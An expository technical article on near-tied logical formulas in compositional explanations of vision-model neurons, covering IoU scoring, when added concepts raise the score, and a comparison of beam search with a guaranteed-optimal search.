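# Near-tied logical formulas in the search for compositional explanations of neurons

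## How a search turns a neuron's activity into a logical formula

A compositional explanation is a logical formula that describes when a single neuron in a neural network is active, using concepts that people have labelled. For example, "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" describes a neuron that responds to water that isn't blue. To find the formula, a program compares thousands of candidates with the neuron's activity on a set of annotated images and returns the one with the best score.

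The highest-scoring formula for a neuron sometimes leads by very little. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) describes a neuron in an image classifier for which "(house AND NOT outdoor garage) OR roof" scores 0.1633 and "(house AND NOT manufactured home) OR roof" scores 0.1632. Someone who reads only the first formula will think the neuron has something to do with garages, while someone who reads only the second will think the same of manufactured homes. To judge whether the difference in scores matters, one has to know how they are computed.

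### Masks and the score

Most of this work concerns convolutional networks, image models in which each neuron applies one filter at every position of an image. The neuron's output for one image is therefore a grid of numbers, called its activation map, with high values where the filter responded strongly. The grid is coarser than the image, so researchers first enlarge it to the image's size by interpolating between neighbouring values.

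Then they discard most of what the map contains. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, pick a threshold $T$ for each neuron such that only 0.5% of its activations, over all positions in all images, lie above it:

$$P(a > T) = 0.005$$

Positions above the threshold become 1 and count as places where the neuron fires, and all others become 0. The resulting grid is the neuron's mask. The 0.5% is a convention of the vision work. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) instead scores formulas against a band of activations between a lower and an upper threshold, so that weaker activations can be explained separately.

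Each concept also has a mask, and the mask for "water" is 1 on every pixel labelled water. The labels come from Broden, a dataset that Bau and colleagues made by merging five annotated image collections and adding eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels (a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as cat, leg and black), and scene labels such as "dining room" cover the whole image. The annotated images are the probe data, which need not be the images the network was trained on.

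A formula gets its mask from the masks of its concepts, position by position: "water OR river" is 1 wherever either concept is 1. Its score is the intersection over union (IoU) of its mask with the neuron's mask. Call a location a hit if the formula holds there and the neuron fires, and an extra if the formula holds and the neuron does not fire. Then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{locations where the neuron fires} + \text{extras}}$$

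Suppose a neuron fires at 1,000 locations and a formula has 400 hits and 1,500 extras. Its IoU is 400/2,500, or 0.16. This is a good score in this field, even though the formula misses 600 of the 1,000 locations and wrongly includes 1,500 others. By comparison, a formula that was true everywhere would score about 0.005, because the neuron fires at only 0.5% of all locations.

### From single labels to formulas

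Single-concept labelling came before logical formulas. Bau and colleagues scored each neuron against all 1,197 concepts and labelled it with the one that had the highest IoU, counting the neuron as a detector for that concept if the score exceeded 0.04. If several concepts exceeded this threshold, they kept only the top one, so the practice of reporting only the best-scoring label dates from the start of the method. For the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels as descriptive, compared with 91% of the labels that other people had written for the same neurons.

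*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) keeps the masks and IoU of Network Dissection but widens the set of candidate labels from single concepts to include formulas that combine them with AND, OR and NOT. A single concept can be a correct but misleading label. The best one for neuron 106 of a network trained to recognise scenes is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, but Mu and Andreas found that the neuron responds to sports fields in general. A formula of ten concepts, which includes pitches, volleyball courts and tennis courts but excludes football fields, reaches 0.17.

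Scoring every candidate formula is impractical. By La Rosa and Gilpin's counting rule, 1,105 concepts and three connectives (OR, AND, AND NOT) give about 12 billion formulas of up to three concepts, and each must be compared with the neuron's activity across the whole probe set. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) describes exhaustive search as infeasible in most settings the field considers. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search, which lengthens formulas one concept at a time and keeps only a fixed number of the best at each step.

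### The search on neuron 483

The worked example is neuron 483 in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. The search starts by scoring every concept alone. "Water" gets an IoU of 0.14 and "river" 0.08. "Blue" gets 0.006, and "NOT blue", which is true of most pixels in most photographs, gets 0.004, roughly the score of a formula that is true everywhere. The ten best candidates go into the beam.

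Next, the program joins each formula in the beam to each concept in the vocabulary with each connective. It scores the resulting candidates, about 33,000 in all, and again keeps ten. One of them is "water OR river", which scores 0.15. Another round produces "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which scores 0.16.

| Formula | IoU |
|---|---|
| river | 0.08 |
| water | 0.14 |
| water OR river | 0.15 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 0.16 |

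Blue is almost useless as a description of this neuron on its own, but it still ends up in the formula because each step draws its new concept from the entire vocabulary, not only from the beam, and the search scores that concept by its effect on the existing formula. Here, subtracting blue locations removes enough extras to outweigh the hits lost with them.

The full formula's IoU is only 0.02 higher than that of "water" alone, though. Elsewhere in the same paper, in an overview of example neurons, Mu and Andreas report an IoU of 0.13 for the same formula and neuron, which is 0.03 lower, and they do not explain the difference. The cause may be a trivial difference in settings. But the discrepancy is larger than either of the two gains that led the search to prefer the longer formula, and if the other scores stayed the same, it would put the full formula below "water".

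The small steps in the search matter because people use the details they add to a formula. For example, a neuron for non-blue water contributes strongly to recognizing swimming holes. When Mu and Andreas made the water blue in a photograph of a swimming hole, several networks classified the scene as a grotto. They got the idea from the "AND NOT blue" at the end of the neuron's formula.

### Usual settings and restrictions

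Search settings are fairly similar across papers. Vocabularies drawn from Broden hold about 1,100 to 1,200 concepts. Mu and Andreas use 1,105 concepts and a beam of ten formulas, while La Rosa and Gilpin use 1,198 concepts and a beam of five. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) note in *CoSy*, a framework for evaluating descriptions of neurons, that the user sets the maximum formula length before the search begins. This maximum is typically three to ten concepts. Mu and Andreas did most of their vision analysis at ten but printed many of their examples at three for readability. Average IoU rises with the maximum, so an IoU score means little unless the maximum length is also reported.

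Two further restrictions limit which formulas the search can find. No concept may appear twice in a formula, and the search adds concepts one at a time on the right, so every formula has the shape ((A ∘ B) ∘ C) ∘ D, where each ∘ stands for one of the connectives. La Rosa and Gilpin state both restrictions as explicit assumptions, which earlier work had mostly left implicit.

The second restriction rules out some natural descriptions. For example, a neuron might fire for red cars and for green doors. The natural description is "(car AND red) OR (door AND green)", but no permitted formula is logically equivalent to it, because the right-hand side of the OR would have to be a pair of concepts. The search will instead return an approximation, perhaps "(car AND red) OR door", and several approximations may score about equally well. La Rosa and Gilpin suspect that neurons with several parallel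 roles will need both longer formulas and a looser version of this rule.

Most searches also restrict the connectives, allowing negation only as AND NOT, attached to something positive, so that a formula cannot hold at a location where none of its concepts is present.

Beam search can also miss good formulas, because it drops those whose early stages score badly before they can improve. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* speeds up the search with a method that provably finds the best formula inside the beam, but not necessarily the best overall. La Rosa and Gilpin have since built a search that finds the best formula possible within the restrictions above.

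### What counts as a near-tie

A near-tie is a set of two or more formulas whose scores for the same neuron on the same probe data differ by less than a stated margin. The margin has to be stated because there seems to be no standard one. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest that one way to handle neurons with several good formulas is to return multiple solutions "within a given threshold", but they don't give a number.

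It is not obvious what the number should be, or even whether it should be absolute or relative. The two formulas for the house-and-roof neuron differ by 0.0001, which is less than a tenth of one per cent of their score. For one neuron in another network, DenseNet-161, La Rosa and Gilpin report formulas at 0.0125 and 0.0122. An absolute margin of 0.0005 makes a near-tie of both pairs. A relative margin of one per cent admits only the first, since 0.0003 is more than two per cent of 0.0125. (A score that low falls under Bau and colleagues' cut-off of 0.04 anyway, and one may doubt whether either formula explains anything.)

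Four quite different situations can bring formulas this close together, and the scores alone do not tell them apart.

The formulas may be data-equivalent, meaning that they differ in logic but mark exactly the same locations in the probe data. La Rosa and Gilpin found a neuron for which beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" and the best-formula search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The two formulas differ only on ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset contains none, so both formulas must have the same IoU, and only an image with a ball pit in a dining room could favour one over the other.

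The winning formula may also owe its place to overfitting. With tens of thousands of candidates at every step, some will fit the probe images slightly better than they would fit new ones. The risk is greatest for rare concepts. Scene labels in Broden have an average of 38 example images each, whereas each colour has about 59,000. The two formulas for the house-and-roof neuron differ in a scene label, outdoor garage or manufactured home, so a handful of photographs could plausibly reverse their order. The main text of Mu and Andreas's paper describes no held-out images for rescoring a finished formula, so we can't tell from their scores how much the search overfits.

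It is also possible that each formula is a true but partial account of the neuron. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Mu and Andreas read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen neurons and judged that 31% fired for at least some unrelated concepts. One of their examples is "operating room OR castle OR bathroom". If a neuron responds to five unrelated concepts and the formula has room for three, different selections of three may score almost the same.

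Finally, the vocabulary may lack the right concept. Mu and Andreas describe a neuron whose formula is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". In the images, these objects share vertical rails, which Broden has no label for. The search therefore has to represent the concept using objects that have rails, and other such objects might have served nearly as well. Such a tie can look like polysemanticity because the formula joins several unrelated nouns with OR, even though the neuron is responding to only one concept.

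## Why many formulas score almost the same

Near-ties occur because a new term can raise a formula's IoU even if it is wrong at more than half of the locations it adds. The search therefore easily finds terms that improve the score slightly, and when there are many such terms, some will improve it by about the same amount.

### When a new term raises the score

Write $I$ for a formula's hits and $U$ for its union, which is the number of locations where the neuron fires plus the formula's extras. The IoU is $I/U$. Joining a new term with OR keeps every location that the formula already marks and usually adds others. Suppose the added locations comprise $i$ hits and $e$ extras. The new hits were already in the union, because the union includes every location where the neuron fires, so only the extras enlarge it:

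$$\frac{I}{U} \longrightarrow \frac{I+i}{U+e}$$

The new score is higher exactly when $(I+i)U > I(U+e)$. Subtracting $IU$ from both sides leaves $iU > Ie$, which is the same as

$$\frac{i}{e} > \frac{I}{U}$$

So adding a term with OR improves the formula if the term's ratio of new hits to new extras is higher than the formula's current IoU. A term that adds hits and no extras always improves it. Only locations that the formula doesn't already mark count as new.

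Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) derived the same inequality in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. They studied which examples a classifier should label positive to maximize F1, a common measure of performance that rises and falls with IoU. Their proof divides the examples into small groups and shows that labelling one more group positive raises F1 if the group's ratio of correct to wrong labels is above the current IoU, also called the Jaccard index.

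It is easier to see what the rule permits if we restate it as a percentage. Let $J$ be the current IoU. Then the share of added locations that are hits has to satisfy

$$\frac{i}{i+e} > \frac{J}{1+J}$$

At an IoU of 0.06 the right-hand side is 5.7%, so an added term can be wrong on about 94% of the locations it adds and still raise the score. Mu and Andreas report a mean IoU of 0.059 for the best single concepts in their scene classifier, so 5.7% is roughly the threshold a second concept typically has to exceed.

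The neuron fires at only 0.5% of all locations, so a term that is right 5.7% of the time is right about eleven times as often as a random selection of locations would be. Such a term has some statistical connection with the neuron, at least in the probe data, but many concepts in a vocabulary of more than a thousand may have a connection that strong.

The rule for AND NOT is the mirror image. Subtracting a term removes some locations from the formula's mask, say $h$ hits and $x$ extras. The lost hits stay in the union, since the neuron still fires there, and the score becomes $(I-h)/(U-x)$. This is an improvement exactly when $(I-h)U > I(U-x)$, or

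$$\frac{h}{x} < \frac{I}{U}$$

Subtraction therefore raises the IoU when the ratio of hits removed to extras removed is lower than the current IoU. For neuron 483, the formula "water OR river" had an IoU of 0.15 before the search added "AND NOT blue". Removing the blue locations could help only if fewer than 13% of them were hits. The same inequality applies to AND, because "A AND B" is A with everything outside B removed.

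In all of these cases, the bar depends on the formula's own score, so it changes with the formula. For example, a concept that is right on 10% of the locations it adds would improve a formula with an IoU of 0.06, where the bar is 5.7%, but would lower the score of one with an IoU of 0.16, where the bar is 13.8%. *Calibrated Surrogate Maximization of Linear-fractional Utility in Binary Classification* (Bao and Sugiyama, 2019) calls measures like F1 and the Jaccard index non-decomposable, meaning that they can't be written as a sum of separate scores for each example. A concept's value to the search therefore depends on the formula it joins.

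Plain accuracy is decomposable, and under it an added term would have to be right more than half the time, which would exclude nearly all of the marginal terms. The same requirement would also make accuracy useless here. The neuron is inactive at 99.5% of locations, so a formula that marks nothing would be 99.5% accurate, and few real concepts could beat it. IoU avoids this problem by ignoring the locations where the neuron is inactive and the formula is false, but this also sets a low bar for new terms.

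### A worked example

If a neuron fires on 1,000 pixels and formula A covers 100 of them (hits) plus 600 others (extras), A's IoU is 100/1,600, or 0.0625. Concept B would add 20 hits and 200 extras, and concept C would add 12 hits and 80 extras. B and C share no pixels.

$$\text{A OR B}: \frac{100+20}{1600+200} = \frac{120}{1800} = 0.0667 \qquad \text{A OR C}: \frac{100+12}{1600+80} = \frac{112}{1680} = 0.0667$$

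Both fractions are exactly 1/15. The two formulas describe the neuron differently, but their scores give no basis for choosing between them.

B and C are far from the only terms that would produce this tie. To bring A up to 1/15, a term has to satisfy $100 + i = (1600+e)/15$, which rearranges to

$$i = 6\tfrac{2}{3} + \frac{e}{15}$$

Every concept on this line gives the same score. One that adds 7 hits and 5 extras (107/1,605) ties with one that adds 10 hits and 50 extras (110/1,650), although the first is right on 58% of the pixels it adds and the second on only 17%. At a score of 1/15, one more hit makes up for fifteen more extras, so a small, fairly precise concept can tie with a large, imprecise one.

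A change of one pixel would also break the tie. If an annotator had missed one of C's 80 extra pixels, A OR C would score 112/1,679, or 0.06671, and beat A OR B by 0.00004. The search would then return A OR C without indicating that the result depended on one pixel.

Much of the problem here comes from the limit on formula length. If the formula has room for another concept, the search can include both B and C and reach 132/1,880, or 0.0702. That removes the tie between them, though other concepts may tie for any remaining place. In Mu and Andreas's results, mean IoU rises from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, or about 0.004 per added concept, which suggests that later concepts add little. When a term adds so little, the differences between competing terms are likely to be even smaller.

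A formula can also reach the same score by getting narrower. If subtracting concept D from A removes 4 hits and 160 extras, the score is 96/1,440, again exactly 1/15. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* recommends looking at several measures together, and two of them distinguish the formulas that tie on IoU. Detection accuracy is the share of the formula's mask where the neuron fires, and activation coverage is the share of the neuron's firing that the mask covers.

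| Formula | Hits | Extras | IoU | Detection accuracy | Activation coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 600 | 0.0625 | 14.3% | 10.0% |
| A OR B | 120 | 800 | 0.0667 | 13.0% | 12.0% |
| A OR C | 112 | 680 | 0.0667 | 14.1% | 11.2% |
| A AND NOT D | 96 | 440 | 0.0667 | 17.9% | 9.6% |

If $p$ is the detection accuracy and $r$ the activation coverage, then

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{IoU}} = \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

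so a formula can give up some of one for more of the other and keep its score. B and C both make the description less accurate than A was alone, and the score goes up anyway because coverage rises by more.

### Logically equivalent formulas

Unlike the formulas in this example, some tied formulas mark the same pixels. In the simplest cases, they are the same formula written in different ways. "(A AND NOT B) AND C" and "(A AND C) AND NOT B" are logically equivalent, so they have the same score on any dataset. The same is true of the six orderings of "A OR B OR C".

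Such duplicates make up more than half of the formulas in the usual search space. La Rosa and Gilpin count the formulas of up to $n$ concepts as

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} c^{\,k-1} \prod_{j=0}^{k-1} (m - j)$$

where $m$ is the number of concepts in the vocabulary and $c$ the number of connectives. The product counts the ways of choosing $k$ different concepts in order, and $c^{\,k-1}$ counts the ways of filling the $k-1$ gaps between them. With 1,198 concepts, three connectives and a maximum length of three, this gives

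$$1{,}198 + 4{,}302{,}018 + 15{,}435{,}640{,}584 \approx 1.5 \times 10^{10}$$

Nearly all of the formulas use the maximum of three concepts. Any three concepts can be written in six orders with nine combinations of connectives, giving 54 formulas. A count by hand shows that only 23 of these are logically distinct. "(A AND NOT B) OR C" accounts for six of the 23, because each order of the concepts has a different meaning, whereas "A AND B AND C" accounts for one. Removing the duplicates at every length leaves about 6.6 billion of the 15.4 billion formulas.

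(La Rosa and Gilpin also give two much larger numbers. They put the work of an exhaustive search at $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ operations, which counts comparisons of individual values and not formulas. They then estimate about 400 million hours at 0.005 seconds per candidate, a figure that fits the number of operations. For 15.4 billion formulas, 0.005 seconds each comes to about 21,000 hours, or roughly two and a half years for one neuron.)

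These ties are harmless if someone notices them, since the formulas mean the same thing. They mostly waste time and clutter any list of high-scoring formulas. La Rosa and Gilpin's search avoids many of them by numbering the concepts and adding them only in numerical order when the same connective comes twice in a row, so it builds "A OR B OR C" once instead of six times. To catch other duplicates, it keeps a short record of recently explored candidates. La Rosa and Gilpin considered checking every new candidate for equivalence with the earlier ones, but the checks would have taken as much time as they saved.

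### Data-equivalent formulas

Two formulas can differ in logic and still mark the same places in a particular dataset. The most important case for these searches is the pair "(A OR B) AND NOT C" and "(A AND NOT C) OR B". NOT C applies to both A and B in the first formula but only to A in the second.

They coincide whenever B and C never overlap, and the proof takes two steps. Subtracting C from "A OR B" is the same as subtracting it from each part:

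$$(A \lor B) \land \neg C = (A \land \neg C) \lor (B \land \neg C)$$

If no location is both B and C, then $B \land \neg C$ marks the same locations as $B$, and the right-hand side becomes $(A \land \neg C) \lor B$, which is the second formula. Conversely, if any location is both B and C, the first formula is false there and the second is true, so the masks differ.

The ball-pit neuron is an example, with flower as A, ball pit as B and dining room as C. La Rosa and Gilpin call the exclusion of ball pits in dining rooms "unverified", because the data contain no case that could contradict it. They attribute this to the order in which beam search builds formulas. The search had already joined "ball pit" and "flower" when it subtracted "dining room", so it could not attach the exclusion to "flower" alone.

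Three more of their example neurons show this pattern. For one, the formulas are "(pasture OR tent) AND NOT sky" and "(pasture AND NOT sky) OR tent", both scoring 0.0611. The other two pair highway with bridge and harbor with hay, again excluding sky. In each case it hardly matters which version one reads. Both pasture formulas remove sky from "pasture", which makes a real difference because "pasture" is a scene label that covers the whole photograph. Only the first also removes sky from "tent", and this changes little because a tent pixel is not normally a sky pixel. The two formulas will probably agree on other images too, if people label those images the same way.

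In the ball pit example, the concepts never overlap because of the labelling scheme. "Ball pit" and "dining room" are both scene labels, and each photograph has only one scene label. Even a picture of a ball pit in a dining room would be labelled as one or the other, so the two formulas would still mark the same places, and more images labelled this way can't distinguish them. Other pairs of concepts may never overlap only because the collection lacks a photograph that shows both, in which case one can look for such a photograph or construct it. Knowing why two concepts never overlap therefore helps in deciding whether to treat formulas as interchangeable.

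Data-equivalence is most extreme in datasets where each location has at most one label. La Rosa and Gilpin used two such datasets, including a version of the scene dataset ADE20K with 847 concepts. In these datasets, "A AND B" marks nothing and "A AND NOT B" marks the same places as A, so only OR can produce a new non-empty mask. With 847 concepts, the counting expression gives about 5.5 billion formulas of up to three concepts, but they can produce only about 101 million different non-empty masks, or one for every 54 formulas.

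Broden is less extreme because its colours and scenes overlap with its objects. Even in Broden, according to La Rosa and Gilpin, most concepts are disjoint, so a search could add "AND NOT" and an irrelevant concept to almost any formula without changing its mask. Their program sets the estimated score of these additions to zero so that the search ignores them.

### Different masks with equal scores

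The remaining ties are between formulas that mark different places, such as A OR B and A OR C. Unlike the other ties, these can mislead a reader about what the neuron does, because the two formulas imply different things about it.

One of La Rosa and Gilpin's neurons closely resembles the worked example. The scores of "(bed AND NOT brown) OR ball pit" and "(bed OR ball pit) OR pillow" differ by 0.0001. Both formulas start from beds and ball pits. The first removes the brown parts of beds and the second adds pillows, and by the rules above these changes can affect the score about equally. A reader who sees only the first formula may conclude that the neuron is sensitive to colour, although the second contains no colour term.

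Different masks probably rarely get exactly the same score in practice. The hits and extras are whole numbers, and with large masks, two different pairs of them would give the same fraction only by coincidence. La Rosa and Gilpin report that whenever their search and beam search returned formulas with different concepts, the scores also differed, even where rounding made the printed figures look equal. An exactly equal score is therefore a hint that two formulas mark the same places, but A OR B and A OR C show that it is not proof.

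Comparing two formulas' masks shows whether the formulas are data-equivalent, meaning that no location belongs to only one mask. If they are not, the locations to inspect are those that belong to only one mask. In the worked example, A OR B marks 920 pixels and A OR C marks 792, and the pixels they share are A's 700. The two masks have an IoU of 0.69 with each other, so most of what they mark is the same, and the formulas differ only in their last concept.

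Tied formulas don't have to share anything, however. A formula's union is at least as large as the set of locations where the neuron fires. If the neuron fires at $N$ locations, then a formula with a score of $J$ has at least $J \times N$ hits. Formulas whose masks don't overlap can't share hits, and together they can't have more than $N$, so

$$\text{number of non-overlapping formulas with score } J \;\le\; \frac{1}{J}$$

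If the score is above 0.5, any two formulas that reach it must overlap. At 0.0667, up to fifteen formulas can reach it without overlapping. The maximum is lower for formulas with many extras. If each had 120 hits, like A OR B, a neuron that fires on 1,000 pixels would still have room for eight that don't overlap.

### Why weakly aligned neurons should have the most ties

Bau and colleagues used an IoU of 0.04 as the cut-off for counting a neuron as a concept detector. Below that value, the bar for a new term is very low and the limit on non-overlapping formulas is very loose.

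| Current IoU | Share of added locations that must be hits | Most non-overlapping formulas with this score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | above 13.8% | 6 |
| 0.06 | above 5.7% | 16 |
| 0.04 | above 3.8% | 25 |
| 0.01 | above 1.0% | 100 |

At 0.01, a term only has to be right about twice as often as a random selection of locations. Many concepts will pass this test, and since no formula captures much of the neuron's behaviour, the ones that pass may be unrelated.

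One can see where this leads by imagining a neuron that has nothing to do with any concept in the vocabulary. A concept that covers a share $f$ of all locations would then be right on 0.5% of them, like any random selection, and its expected IoU would be about

$$\frac{0.005f}{0.005 + 0.995f}$$

For a concept that covers a tenth of the images' area this is 0.0048, and for one that covers everything it is 0.0050. All the unrelated concepts in between fall within a range of 0.0002, and their order depends only on size, with the broadest scoring highest. Lipton and colleagues prove the equivalent result for classifiers, that if the scores carry no information, labeling every example positive gives the highest expected F1. Real neurons below the cut-off usually have somewhat higher scores than these unrelated concepts would give, but the closer they are to that level, the more their formulas'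 scores will bunch together.

There is some indirect evidence that weak neurons have more near-ties. La Rosa and Gilpin say that their search can become much slower for neurons with an IoU below 0.04, because there is no clear alignment and the combinations of concepts "are all similar". The search discards a candidate once its highest possible score falls below a level that some other formula is sure to reach, so it slows down when it can't rule candidates out. On Broden, it had to compute an exact score for an average of 47 formulas per neuron in ResNet-18, against 233 in AlexNet and 241 in DenseNet-161, and the formulas printed for the latter two networks tend to have lower scores. But these are counts of formulas with a high estimated maximum, whose actual scores may be quite different, and the counts vary enormously from neuron to neuron. La Rosa and Gilpin do not count the ties themselves,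 so the claim that weak neurons have the most is still a prediction from the arithmetic. Counting near-ties at different levels of IoU would test it.

Such a count would depend on the margin. A fixed margin of 0.0005 is more than 1% of a score of 0.04 but only about 0.3% of a score of 0.16. Neurons with low scores would therefore show more near-ties even if their formulas' scores were proportionally no closer together. A margin set as a percentage of the score would remove this effect and make the comparison between neurons fairer.

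A neuron can also be weakly aligned with its best formula when the IoU is high. The 0.04 cut-off suits neurons whose masks cover 0.5% of locations, where a formula that is always true scores 0.005. In their language experiments, on a model that compared a premise with a hypothesis, Mu and Andreas instead counted a neuron as firing whenever its activation was above zero. Neuron 473 got a formula with an IoU of 0.586, which would be extremely high in vision. The formula requires the premise to contain a noun and the hypothesis not to contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". Nearly every pair of sentences presumably satisfies this, so the score may be little more than the proportion of pairs on which the neuron fires. Mu and Andreas list the neuron as one that their concepts don't explain well. A better measure of alignment would be how far the best formula's score exceeds that of a formula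 that is always true. By this measure, neuron 473 could be as weakly aligned as a vision neuron with an IoU of 0.01, and excluding other uncommon words might have scored almost as well as excluding these three.

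## Comparing beam search with a search guaranteed to find the best formula

Several of the near-tied pairs above come from a 2026 paper that La Rosa and Gilpin published at ICML, a machine learning conference. They wanted to know how often beam search misses the best formula, so they built a search guaranteed to find it and ran both searches on the same neurons. For some of the neurons where the results differed, they printed both formulas.

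The experiment matters for ties because a formula can be doubtful for two reasons. The search may have missed a much better formula, or several formulas may have nearly the same score. A better search can find a missed formula, but it can't resolve a near-tie.

### Bounds on what a partial formula can reach

Beam search keeps the partial formulas with the highest current scores. The search guaranteed to find the best formula instead ranks partial formulas by the scores their extensions could reach. For each one, it calculates an upper bound that no extension can exceed and a lower bound that at least one extension is sure to reach.

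The slides for La Rosa and Gilpin's conference talk give bounds for four concepts at the start of a search. With the concepts renamed A to D, they are:

| Starting concept | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| D | 0.27 | 0.62 |

Some formula that starts with B will score at least 0.31, so the search can discard any candidate with an upper bound below 0.31. None of the four has a bound that low, so the search extends A, which has the highest upper bound. Suppose it later completes a formula whose exact score is 0.65. The threshold rises to 0.65, and the search discards D, because nothing that starts with D can exceed 0.62. With 1,198 concepts, three connectives and a maximum length of three, discarding D removes about 12.9 million formulas. The search stops when no remaining candidate could beat the best score found.

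To see why this finds the highest score, suppose the best formula scores $s$. Every partial formula that leads to it has an upper bound of at least $s$, because the best formula is one of its extensions. The threshold never exceeds $s$, because some formula always reaches the threshold and no formula scores more than $s$. The upper bounds of these partial formulas therefore never fall below the threshold.

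This argument holds only if the bounds are never wrong, and the search is practical only if they are quick to compute. La Rosa and Gilpin meet both requirements by separating locations that have exactly one label from locations that have several. Concepts can't overlap at a location with one label, so the effect of each connective there is predictable. With OR, for example, the two concepts' counts add up. The only uncertainty comes from locations with several labels, where two concepts may or may not overlap.

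The slides illustrate this with "dog OR white":

| | dog | white | dog OR white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits with one label | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Extras with one label | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hits with several labels | 2 | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Extras with several labels | 1 | 1 | 1 to 2 |

If the two hits for "dog" are the same locations as the two for "white", the combined formula has two hits among locations with several labels. If they are all different, it has four. Suppose the neuron fires at ten locations. The lowest possible IoU combines the fewest hits with the most extras, and the highest does the reverse:

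$$\frac{1+2}{10+2+2} = 0.21 \qquad\qquad \frac{1+4}{10+2+1} = 0.38$$

The program gets this range from stored counts, without comparing any masks.

To bound the extensions of a formula, the search makes optimistic assumptions about the concepts that could be added. If two more concepts can be added, the upper bound for OR uses the two largest hit counts in the vocabulary and assumes that those concepts add no extras. AND and AND NOT can't add hits, so their upper bounds depend on how many extras they might remove. The upper bounds are often far too high, which slows the search, but it is still guaranteed to find the best formula.

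The search can calculate these bounds from totals for the whole dataset or image by image. Suppose "white" has 100 hits, all in one photograph, and "table" has 100 hits, all in another. Based on the totals, "white AND table" could have up to 100 hits, but counting by image shows that it has none. Counting by image takes much longer, so the search uses totals to decide which candidates to store and refines the bounds of only the most promising ones. When it scores a finished formula exactly, it also reuses the exact counts for other candidates that begin the same way. This corrects the bounds of about 2,000 to 3,000 candidates per neuron.

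In ResNet-18, the guaranteed search calculated bounds for an average of 128 million candidate formulas per neuron and extended about 354,000 of them. It computed exact scores for only 47, compared with nearly 54,000 for plain beam search.

### Running times

La Rosa and Gilpin timed the searches on 50 randomly chosen neurons from each of three networks, using Broden, a maximum length of three concepts and a beam of five formulas. These are the average times in seconds per neuron:

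| Search | ResNet-18 | AlexNet | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-formula search | 5,768 | 6,949 | 7,699 |
| Plain beam search | 5,929 | 6,673 | 6,556 |
| Beam search with the 2023 speed-up | 102 | 159 | 135 |
| Beam search with the new bounds | 123 | 149 | 144 |

The 2023 speed-up comes from *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. All three versions of beam search return the same formulas, so the comparison below applies to each.

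The guaranteed search takes about as long as the plain beam search that Mu and Andreas introduced. It is slightly faster on ResNet-18 and slower on the other two networks, and its times vary more from neuron to neuron. An exhaustive search would take about 21,000 hours per neuron by the earlier calculation, about 13,000 times as long as the guaranteed search's 1.6 hours.

But few people who care about speed would choose plain beam search today. At the average times above, explaining all 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 would take about 15 hours with the 2023 version of beam search and 34 days with the best-formula search. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest running beam search first and using the slower method only on neurons that seem interpretable.

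The gap narrows or reverses when the labels are simpler. On the ADE20K data, where concepts never overlap, the best-formula search took 91 seconds per ResNet-18 neuron and plain beam search took 450. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the experiment used 25 concepts and the best-formula search took less than a tenth of a second.

The generous assumptions about future concepts add up, so the upper bounds become less useful as the maximum formula length grows. La Rosa and Gilpin say that the guaranteed search could, in theory, be infeasible for long formulas. The comparison below uses formulas of up to three concepts, so it doesn't show how often Mu and Andreas's search for ten-concept formulas missed the best one.

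### How often the two searches disagree

The two searches returned different formulas for 9% of neurons in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. The slides add a fourth network, EfficientViT, at 26%. La Rosa and Gilpin sort the differing pairs by whether the concepts differ and whether the scores do. In this table, the three middle columns divide up the neurons on which the searches disagreed, and the last column gives a share of all neurons:

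| Network | Different formula | Different concepts and IoU | Same concepts, different IoU | Same concepts, equal IoU | Beam search scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 76% | 6% | 17% | 7.5% |
| AlexNet | 23% | 93% | 5% | 2% | 22.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 73% | 0% | 27% | 28% |
| EfficientViT | 26% | 67% | 25% | 8% | 24% |

The last column is calculated from the others. For ResNet-18, 17% of the 9% had equal scores, so beam search found a formula with a lower score for about 7.5% of neurons.

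La Rosa and Gilpin's abstract describes 10–40% of beam-search explanations as suboptimal, a range that includes the pairs with equal scores. This use of "suboptimal" is confusing because the guarantee is about IoU, and a formula that equals the highest IoU is also optimal. They have a reason for counting these pairs, since the beam-search formula can contain an untested exclusion, as it does for the ball-pit neuron. But that is an objection to the formula's wording, which IoU doesn't measure, and beam search did not miss a higher-scoring formula in those cases.

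When the concepts are the same but the scores differ, the disagreement is usually mild. In one example, beam search returned "(table OR sink) AND white", which scores 0.036, while the best formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", which scores 0.040. Both relate the neuron to tables, sinks and white things, but the best formula doesn't require the sinks to be white.

The rate of disagreement doesn't seem to depend much on the usual activation threshold. La Rosa and Gilpin repeated the comparison on 50 DenseNet-161 neurons with a broader range of high activations, and the searches disagreed on 33% of them. The two formulas had equal scores in only 6% of those disagreements.

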